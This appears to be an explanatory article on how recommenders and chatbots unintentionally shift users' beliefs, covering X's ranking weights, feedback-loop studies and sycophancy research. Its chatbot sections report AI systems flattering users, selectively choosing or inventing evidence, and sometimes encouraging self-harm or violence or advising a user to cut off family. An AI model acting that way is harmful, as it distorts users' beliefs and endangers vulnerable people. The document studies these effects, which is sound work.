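# Unintended influence of AI content systems on beliefs and behaviour, and how operators can anticipate it

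## How content systems influence people without anyone intending it

Content systems are programs that choose or write what people read, watch and listen to. A recommender system selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed or the next video on a streaming service. A chatbot answers in conversation, and a writing assistant drafts text that its user may send to someone else. All of them can change what people believe, want and do. Propagandists and fraudsters exploit these systems on purpose, which is a separate subject, but much of the influence is unintended. The operator is the organisation that runs a system and decides what to train it for. Unintended influence arises because the operator sets a numerical target and the system learns to produce outputs that reach it partly by changing its users.

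### How a recommender ranks items

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed, so the steps of a large recommender are open to view. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate items, posts that might plausibly interest this person. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others, as X (2026) explains in the documentation of the code, come from a search of the whole network for posts that match the user's past behaviour. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then estimates how likely this particular user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. A developer's reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty such predictions for every post. The software multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

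score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The system then adjusts the scores, for example by cutting them 25% for posts from accounts the user does not follow. The 50 highest-scoring posts go through a last round of safety checks, and 35 reach the screen.

In August 2026 X published the weights too. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will take the action, regardless of how many others already have, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect the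 score. By early December the weights had changed to 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the code releases.

Other platforms work similarly. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes a formula meant to capture how much showing an item benefits the user, its maker, the platform and society. On most platforms, that formula is mainly a weighted sum of predicted interactions, which the industry calls engagement. Engineers don't write rules to favour quarrels or cat videos. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and that its neural network learns relevance from each user's past actions.

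### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a large language model, a neural network that a developer trains on an enormous amount of text to predict how the text continues. This stage, called pre-training, teaches the model language and many facts. It also exposes the model to the ways people influence one another. Novels, for example, contain plenty of manipulation, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a model can learn to imitate it.

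The developer then trains the model further on judgements of its answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method, in which a second model learns from human choices to predict which answers people prefer. Its score serves as the reward signal, so training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers now add much material that models generate from written descriptions of good behaviour, but human feedback is still central, according to the same paper. Some companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users.

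### How a proxy comes apart from the aim

An operator may want people to be glad they opened the app, or to leave a conversation better informed, but it can record only clicks, replies, minutes spent and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real aim.

Suppose a parent opens a feed, and either of two posts could appear at the top. One is the school's notice of a new bus timetable. In the other, someone from the same town says that parents who drive their children to school are selfish. With X's August weights and invented probabilities, the feed might score the posts as follows.

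| Predicted action | Weight | Timetable notice | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% → 0.050 | 4% → 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 6% → 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% → −0.022 | 0.2% → −0.086 |
| Score | | 0.078 | 0.234 |

The accusation scores three times as high. The parent dislikes it but replies anyway. The penalty for "not interested" would reverse the ranking only if the parent's chance of pressing that button rose from 0.2% to about 0.56%, and someone angry enough to reply may not think to press it. After some weeks of reading such posts at breakfast, the parent believes the town is bitterly divided over the school run and has begun to write more sharply too. Nobody at the company chose either change. An engineer gave replies a high weight because they look like conversation, and the network learned which posts draw them.

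Facebook's own data showed a gap between what people engage with and what they say they like. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a group of recommender experts, quotes a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called the pattern natural. The experts reject that word because ranking rewards such posts and creators respond by making more of them. Both views have some merit. People were probably drawn to provocative content before feeds existed, but how much of it a feed contains depends on ranking weights that the operator sets. The operator also has a commercial reason not to change those weights because, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observes, session length, engagement and return visits represent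 attention that a platform can sell to advertisers.

For chatbots, the proxy is user approval. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which users of Anthropic's Claude had left feedback. They flagged those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that users had given these a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The finding concerns only potential distortion, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next, and the higher ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to somebody. Still, a developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding the answers in the flagged conversations. The best-known result of training on approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2025, sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a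 ChatGPT update within days.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating and shifting preferences

Almost any contact with a content system changes a person in some way, and most of these changes are harmless or welcome. When someone asks a chatbot about giving up meat, the chatbot informs them if it supplies relevant facts, such as how much iron lentils contain, and leaves the conclusion to them. It persuades them if it openly argues for a conclusion and they can weigh the argument and reject it. It manipulates them if it bypasses or exploits their judgement, for instance by playing on a fear of illness that the evidence does not support. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind article, draws a similar line between facts that help people choose in their own interest and pressure that exploits emotional or cognitive weak points.

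People can be manipulated with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping somebody off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes. They treat deception, which tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, as one special case of manipulation. The line between manipulation and persuasion is also unclear. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, yet the pictures do not clearly count as manipulation.

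A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or values that the system's output causes. Information, argument, manipulation or plain exposure can each bring it about. For example, a user who is shown bean recipes for a year may no longer want steak. People's tastes also change without any software, so some researchers compare the shift with the "natural" one that would have occurred without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues ask what "without" should mean. The comparison could be with a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first), random items, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and each choice may give a different answer. None of these comparisons shows whether the shift was bad. Counting every significant change as manipulation would be worse, since a program that chooses maths exercises has to change pupils to be useful.

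Sharma and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by looking at the state a conversation leaves the user in. They say a conversation disempowers people to the extent that it leaves them with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. A change of habit does not count unless it involves one of these. For example, someone who cares about a local forest and lets an AI assistant write a public comment that misstates their position has acted against their values, even though they still see the facts correctly and care as much as before.

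### Whether manipulation requires intent

Scholars disagree about whether anyone, or anything, can manipulate without meaning to. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, from Susser and colleagues, requires influence that is both intentional and covert. Another, from Baron, asks only that the manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about how to reach it. Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger themselves sort the possible criteria under four headings:

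- Incentive: changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This implies nothing about consciousness, and the designers remain responsible.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is attempting to change them.
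- Harm: on one proposal, the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted.

The argument for requiring intent is that "manipulation" would otherwise cover accidents. A recommender that tries random items while it learns may once happen on something covert and harmful that also raises its reward. Calling this manipulation seems too strong if the system does not do it reliably. The argument against is that there is no agreed way to detect intent in software. Most proposed tests require knowing the system's objective and how it represents the world, and that representation cannot be inspected in a language model. It may be more practical to test behaviour by changing how the system's outputs affect people and seeing whether it adapts to keep its influence.

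The remaining criteria have weaknesses too. A system may have an incentive but never learn to exploit it because it lacks the data or capacity. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses the guilt trip as a counterexample to covertness, since emotional pressure can work openly. Applying the harm criterion requires deciding which changes are bad, and no decision about political opinions will satisfy everybody.

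Whether an operator who meant no harm has run a manipulative system depends on how manipulation is defined. If manipulation requires human intent, a feed that misinforms a parent is not manipulative unless someone intended it to be. If it is enough that the system itself reliably pursues influence, the staff's good faith does not settle the question, and the operator has to test how the system behaves. If the criteria are incentives, covertness and harm, a company can run a manipulative product without knowing it. It must then examine what training rewards, what users understand about the system, and how they fare compared with people the system did not reach.

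Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests borrowing from negligence law and asking whether the harm was foreseeable. Under that standard, an operator would gain little by not looking for possible harms. Whether or not the effects count as "manipulation", incentives are the most useful place to start when anticipating them. An operator can examine incentives before anyone is harmed, and Carroll and colleagues expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from them.

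### Individuals, groups and producers

The parent's false picture of the town is an effect on one user. Effects on groups can look quite different, because the average change may be reassuringly small even when a few people change a great deal. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand, but rates of disempowerment potential were substantially higher where people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Relations within a group can also change. If every parent in town sees the accusation, those who drive and those who cycle may come to distrust each other, even if no one's opinions change much.

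Ranking also influences producers. On social media they are largely the same people as the readers, and Mummalaneni et al. (2026) suggest that engagement from peers may motivate them to use the platform more. Some adapt deliberately. Four days after X released its weights, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed them on to people who post for a living. By December, according to Mick's reading of the code, X had added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click, with a note that predicted replies to posts with these labels no longer count. The public code does not show whether the rule is in force. Ranking can also influence people who read only a chronological feed, because they still see posts that producers wrote to rank well.

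### Randomised comparison and effect size

People who choose an algorithmic feed, which orders posts by predicted response, differ from those who choose a chronological one, so a difference in their opinions is weak evidence of the feed's effect. A randomised comparison instead assigns people to groups by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so a later gap larger than chance would produce is due to the system. King describes studies that randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model or to a baseline without AI. Researchers have also randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed.

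An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. An operator that already uses such tests to compare clicks can add questions about beliefs or regrets. When users share a network, these tests miss effects that reach both groups. For example, if a new ranking changes what producers write, both groups read the result.

Researchers often express the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people already differ on the outcome. If answers on a 100-point scale of trust in one's neighbours have an SD of 20, a feed that lowers the average by 2 points has an effect of 0.1 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve and everyone shifts equally, the person in the middle drops to about the 46th percentile of the old distribution. The same 0.1 SD could also come from one person in twenty falling by 2 SD while the other nineteen don't change, so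 operators have to look at how the effect varies between people as well as its average.

An operator therefore starts by tracing how the system affects its users and checking whether training rewards changing them. Next it chooses measures of what users believe, value and regret, tests each change before release, and runs experiments on live users to detect slower effects. It also monitors for harms too rare for experiments to detect. When it finds one, it has to correct the fault and check that the correction worked. Throughout, it answers to regulators and outside auditors.

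## Tracing feedback loops in a recommender system

A recommender system is trained on user behaviour, which depends partly on what the system has already shown people. Because of this feedback loop, a small change to a feed can have effects that are hard to predict from the change alone. Operators can foresee some of them by drawing a diagram of the loop before they change anything.

### Drawing the loop

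The drawing has to include what the system shows, what it records, what the operator retrains and how often, and who else adapts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in most of these for one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users.

| Question | Short-video platform |
|---|---|
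| What does the system show? | About 400 videos per user per day, one at a time and full screen, from several million candidates |
| What does it record? | Viewing time, likes, shares and other actions. A typical user watches about 120 of the 400 videos for five seconds or more |
| What does the operator retrain, and how often? | A numerical profile of each user, mostly from that user's own history, and components that all users share. Updates run in batches, not in real time |
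| Who else adapts? | Creators, who are often viewers too, and the staff who set ranking weights and run campaigns |

The layout of the screen affects what the records mean. On this platform every video fills the screen, so a user who swipes away quickly has seen the video and rejected it. On a shopping site, a customer who didn't click on a product may never have noticed it. It also helps to list what the system does not record, such as whether someone wishes they had gone to bed an hour earlier.

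Each arrow in the drawing should be labelled with its delay. Viewers react within seconds, the next batch update comes later, and creators may need weeks to change what they film. A test that ends before the slowest of these reactions will miss the effect of that reaction.

### Selective data

The system's records cover only the items it showed. If a ranker wrongly estimates that someone dislikes gardening, it shows them no gardening videos and so collects no evidence that would correct the estimate. Clicks are also an ambiguous sign of interest, since people click on an item partly because it was at the top.

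*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the effects of feedback loops on 100 users whose tastes never changed. The recommender trained only once in some runs, while in others it retrained every round on all the data so far, including choices its own recommendations had influenced. Repeated retraining made users' choices more alike without making the users better off, and those who got the least value from their choices had converged the most. A feedback loop can therefore make behaviour more uniform even when nobody's preferences change.

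Selective data also distorts testing. Chaney and colleagues point out that an operator who compares new rankers on old logs will tend to favour those that resemble the one that produced the logs.

### How a loop amplifies a preference

Users' preferences may change as well. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. An "echo chamber" is the change in a person's interest after repeated exposure, and a "filter bubble" is the system's selection of limited content. In the paper's simulation, a user's interest in an item rises a little with each click and falls a little each time the user ignores it. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions on how interest drifts, interest in an item that keeps coming back becomes extreme. The ranker affects only how fast this happens. It happened fastest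 when the ranker always served the items whose appeal grew quickest, and slowest when it chose items at random.

Better prediction can therefore speed up narrowing. Jiang and colleagues proposed slowing it through exploration, or showing some items that the ranker would not otherwise pick, and by steadily adding new items to the pool. Exploration is less reliable because it can also find the item that captures the user's interest. The proof assumes that interest can reinforce itself without limit, so it does not account for boredom.

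Two years later, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook (2021) similarly found in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* that even a slight drift towards recommended items is enough to fill a feed with one category.

A toy model shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and does not describe any real platform. Let x be a person's interest in a topic, from 0 to 1, and s the topic's share of their feed. In each round, interest moves part of the way towards the feed share:

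x′ = x + a(s − x), where s = x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k)

Here, a is how quickly interest moves towards exposure, and k is how strongly the ranker favours the stronger interest. Take someone with a slight preference for local politics, x = 0.55, and let a = 0.1. With k = 2, local politics gets a feed share of 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 0.60. The person's interest then rises to about 0.555, which raises the feed share in the next round.

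| Round | Interest, k = 0.5 | Interest, k = 1 | Interest, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

With k = 2, local politics takes up 98% of the feed by round 30, and interest keeps rising towards 1. Someone who started at 0.45 would drift towards 0, so two people who start with nearly the same interest end up far apart. With k = 1, the feed matches the person's interest, so the interest doesn't change. With k below 1, interest returns to 0.5. The value of a affects only how fast interest changes.

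In a real ranker, k corresponds to how strongly the feed concentrates on the highest-scoring items. The framework of Bhagat and colleagues has a parameter for this, β. A feed that samples posts in proportion to predicted interest has a k near 1. One that sorts posts by score and shows only the top few behaves as if k were large, and X's feed is closer to this second kind. Rules that limit repetition lower k, and exploration usually does too. The drift can occur even if the ranker only predicts the next click and does no long-term planning.

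The formula implies that log(s/(1 − s)) = k · log(x/(1 − x)), so an operator could estimate k as the slope of the first quantity plotted against the second across many users. The measure of users' interest has to come from outside the feed, for example from a survey, because clicks already reflect what the feed offered. Friends, work and boredom also change people's interests, so the operator could use the estimate to work out which way the feed pushes people but not how far they will move.

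Operators can weaken a feedback loop without reducing engagement. Bhagat and colleagues describe an experiment in which a large video recommender ranked borderline nudity lower for people who had consistently seen a lot of it. These people saw less of it, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

### Narrower people and concentrated demand

A feedback loop can increase the variety in each person's choices while reducing the variety across all users. Suppose ten people each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads all of them to buy coffee as well. Each person now buys two things instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all sales. Researchers call this the diversity paradox.

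*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in simulated Amazon shopping. Four months later, the team revised half of that conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). The second study started from the real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm, then simulated two further years with eight different recommenders. Each simulated user made as many choices per day as the real person had. The user took an item from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose alone from a mix of popular items (40%), personal favourites (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). The recommender retrained every month.

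The team measured individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few dominate. Month by month, individual diversity fell at every adoption rate. People in runs with higher adoption rates started with more varied consumption and declined along a similar path, so their consumption was generally still more even at the end of the two years, slightly so on Amazon and much more so on Last.fm. The static evaluation compared runs only at that point, which made recommendations seem to broaden people's tastes.

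The researchers go too far in calling the apparent gain in diversity illusory. The adoption rates included zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation, so some of the narrowing must come from the habits that the researchers gave their simulated users. An operator needs the curve over time to see whether people are narrowing, and a comparison of the same month with and without recommendations to see how much the recommender contributes.

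Even a fall in the Gini coefficient can be misread as a sign that people are discovering new music. The recommender SpectralCF made listening on Last.fm more even, but listeners discovered almost nothing new and only spread their plays more evenly over music they already knew.

The evidence for concentration across users is clearer on Amazon. Under SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for total demand rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one group of products, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of an electrical outlet by 86%. Under three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between shoppers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, where far more items compete for each listener, overlap rose by at most about 15%, so a result from one catalogue may not hold for another.

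### Language models inside recommenders

Some newer recommenders are generative. Older systems score each item separately, while generative ones represent each item as a short sequence of codes and produce the next item's codes one by one, much as a language model produces words. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two recommenders of each kind over 15 rounds, retraining them after every round. For office products, the average overlap between two users' recommendations at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 and 0.14 for the older systems and 0.11 and 0.06 for the generative ones.

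The advantage was not uniform. For toys, one generative system ended with the lowest overlap of the four systems and the other, built on a large language model, with the highest. Most systems also narrowed the range of categories that each user saw. Codes based on which items the same people buy led to more narrowing than codes based on what the items are. Larger models kept more niche products within reach. A language model simulated the users and had to choose one of five items in every round. Real customers can close the app, so these results are better for comparing designs than for predicting how far people's choices will narrow.

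Other operators use language models to prepare data for a conventional recommender. Some of the training data in the loop then describes behaviour or traits that a model made up. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, had a model write profiles of 5,400 users of a film site from their viewing histories. The model gave 93% of users an occupation that did not match the records. It described many as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the data. Recommenders trained on such profiles, or on extra interactions that a model had invented, favoured popular items more than users' real choices did. A system in which the language model picked the items itself did not, possibly because 4% to 13% of the items it recommended did not exist.

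Park and colleagues then ran the loop for five rounds and recorded every recommendation as if the user had accepted it. On the film data, for 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that drew most of the model's attention was one the system had added. When real choices made up half of the new records, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%, and the recommendations became more accurate over the rounds instead of less. The first condition is a stress test, since no real audience accepts every recommendation, but operators still have a reason to label machine-made records and keep enough real choices in the training data.

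### The sleep-reminder experiment

Simulations cannot establish how real users and a real ranker respond to each other, but the experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed on the Chinese short-video platform comes closer. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small bonus to the reminders' scores for these users. The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in a user's feed, so each person received at most one boosted clip among about 400 videos a day.

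Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group and total use was 2.18% higher. These increases were 0.057 and 0.020 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between users. But only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. If the additional recipients account for the whole effect, their late-night use rose by about 93%, a large increase for a single clip.

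Late-night use stayed 3.6% to 6.9% above the control group's for all eight weeks after the campaign. Total use rose by a little under 1% for about six weeks, but this increase is less certain because each weekly estimate is only about twice its standard error.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by forced exploration. They argue that before the campaign, the ranker was showing some users less celebrity-related content than they would have watched. Because it rarely tested this content on them, it collected little data that could correct its estimates until the reminders provided some. In their model, the platform changes a feed only if its estimate of a user's interest moves by more than some threshold. Suppose the estimate is 0.30, the true interest is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05. Routine data might move the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, to 0.32, without changing the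 feed. If the campaign data moved it four tenths of the way, to 0.38, the feed would change and stay changed after the bonus ended.

The campaign group's feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, they contained relatively more content about gaming (up 3.9%), anime and sport, and less about books (down 2.4%), cars and current affairs. Each shift is small, since gaming made up only about 4% of the average feed before. But the categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment. Live-stream viewing, which the video ranker does not control, did not change.

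There are several rival explanations:

- The clips may have been persuasive or novel. Luo and colleagues would then expect the effect to fade soon after the campaign, and it lasted for weeks.
- They may have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. In that case viewers should have become likelier to watch related videos in particular when the feed offered them. In fact they became likelier to watch almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities.
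- They may have made people fonder of the app in general. Luo and colleagues cannot exclude this, although the flat figures for live streams count against it.
- Some viewers may simply have got used to staying up. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns and not reshape the feed. But the ranker takes the time of day into account, so people who watch later might see a different mix even without retraining.

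If forced exploration explains the change, the change should be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the ranker had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups could be due to chance, so the pattern is only weak evidence for forced exploration.

Retraining is therefore a plausible explanation, but Luo and colleagues inferred it from the feeds and did not observe the model's updates. An operator could test it directly by keeping the campaign responses of a random half of recipients out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high in that half too, the lasting change would be in the users and not in the ranker. Components shared by all users complicate both this test and the original comparison. Through them, the campaign may also have changed the control group's feeds, in which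 case the true effect is larger than the estimate.

The campaign was meant to reduce late-night viewing but increased it, and the random assignment supports this finding whatever the mechanism. Nobody measured sleep or whether viewers were glad of the extra videos. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately to discover unmet demand. This would suit an operator that wants more viewing, but it would undermine an effort to reduce it. A diagram of the loop needs an arrow from every warning, reminder or temporary boost to the training data, and the operator has to keep measuring for weeks after each one ends.

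### What creators learn from ranking

All these studies concentrate on the audience, but creators respond to ranking too. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that when ranking by engagement rewards some messages, people who post learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes what everyone can read. Experiments disagree about whether ranked feeds change political opinions, but this effect on supply could be serious even if the feed persuaded no one directly. The article is a commentary that argues for a mechanism and does not measure the size of the effect.

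In a hypothetical example, 20% of local posts are accusations, like the one about the school run in the previous section, and the rest are notices, like the school's timetable. Each accusation reaches three times as many people as a notice, and each month's posts copy the previous month's in proportion to their reach. Accusations would then make up 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of posts after one month, 69% after two and 87% after three. Real posters adapt far less completely, since the school still has to publish its timetable. But in this example the mix of posts changes even though readers' tastes and the operator's ranking weights stay the same.

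Creator adaptation also weakens one of the safeguards that Jiang and colleagues proposed, a growing supply of new items. New items prevent narrowing only if they differ from the old ones, and creators who copy whatever ranked well last month add little variety. Comparisons between groups of readers largely miss this loss of variety, but an operator can look for it by randomly sampling new posts each month, before any ranking, and tracking how the mix changes.

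## Tracing how chatbots and writing assistants change their users

A chatbot's feedback loop can close within one conversation, whereas a recommender's usually runs through retraining and takes days or weeks. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so what the user says shapes the reply, which then shapes what the user says next. Many chatbots also have a memory feature that carries notes into later conversations. A diagram that shows only retraining would miss these effects.

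### How agreement can build a false belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In the model, they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
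2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, much like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot passes on one fact. An impartial reply picks at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief.

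The user starts out 50% confident in the falsehood and assumes every reply is impartial. Each supporting fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the user passes 99% confidence when supporting facts outnumber opposing ones by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level of confidence a catastrophic spiral.

The study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but became more common when just one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user said last, so a chance lean in the early rounds grows, even though the chatbot has no aim of persuading anyone. A control chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users.

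Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose every reply is sycophantic but true. When the user voices the false belief, the chatbot can find a supporting fact 64% of the time, because only one of its two facts has to fit (1 − 0.6²). When the user voices the true belief, both facts point the wrong way only 16% of the time. If p is the user's confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is

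0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This passes 50% when p is about 0.71. Below that tipping point, the replies tend to bring the user back to the truth, and above it they tend to push the user further away. If 60% of replies are sycophantic and the rest impartial, the tipping point rises to about 0.85. If fewer than roughly 42% are sycophantic, there is no tipping point. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of the share of sycophantic replies from the leading models of 2025.

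How far these results apply to real people depends on the simulations' assumptions. The simulated user reasons flawlessly but wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore added a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies and estimates how often it does so. This user spiralled far less, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between a tenth and half of the replies were sycophantic. Above half, the flattery became easy to detect. Selected true facts misled this user more than invented ones did, probably because the selection is harder to notice.

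The informed user's risk must be small. By a standard result in probability, a reasoner who starts at even odds with a correct model of the source will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about once in 99 times, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the reasoner thought possible. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from misjudging the chatbot rather than from rational updating. Even so, a risk of one in a thousand would affect a million people if a product had a billion users.

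The model also assumes that the user hears about vaccines from nobody else. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical paper, finds that genuine outside information can dislodge a rigid false belief. Someone who still argues with friends is better protected than the simulated user, while someone who has withdrawn from them is much closer to the model's conditions. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice.

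Chandra and colleagues go too far in treating their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a chatbot's influence. A person who pays the chatbot little attention, or asks it questions without revealing an opinion, could do better.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran an experiment on the selection of evidence with 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and received another example. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

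| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour of GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule one-fifth as often as those who saw random examples, yet they grew more confident. In a fifth group, Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to flatter participants but not how to choose examples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. The choice of evidence may therefore matter more than warm wording. The comparison between the unmodified chatbot and random examples was exploratory, and 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating. The task took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the answer, so although it shows how false confidence can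 begin, it doesn't show how delusions begin.

### Delusions in real conversations

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They had a language model label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand, agreeing with it 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a living version of a character. Another asked for a message that would preserve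 the chatbot's personality and pasted it into one new conversation after another, so starting a new conversation no longer interrupted the belief.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. After 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. After messages about violence towards others, they encouraged violence in a third of cases according to one passage of the paper, but 17% according to another. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

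These people came forward because they had been harmed, and the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much flattery ordinary conversations contain or how the same people would have fared with a different chatbot. Jared Moore was careful when he told the news site Futurism that chatbots seem to "encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

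Clinical reports have similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. They also cite a case study by Pierre and colleagues of one person whose psychosis began during chatbot use. Such reports show that doctors are seeing these patients, but they can't show how many would have fallen ill anyway.

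Psychotic illness may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. Someone entering a psychotic episode may stop sleeping, avoid friends and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the illness explains both the conversations and the beliefs. Delusions have long drawn on new technology. A 1919 paper described patients who believed an "influencing machine" controlled them. Chatbots also have so many users that some will, by coincidence, have a first episode while using one.

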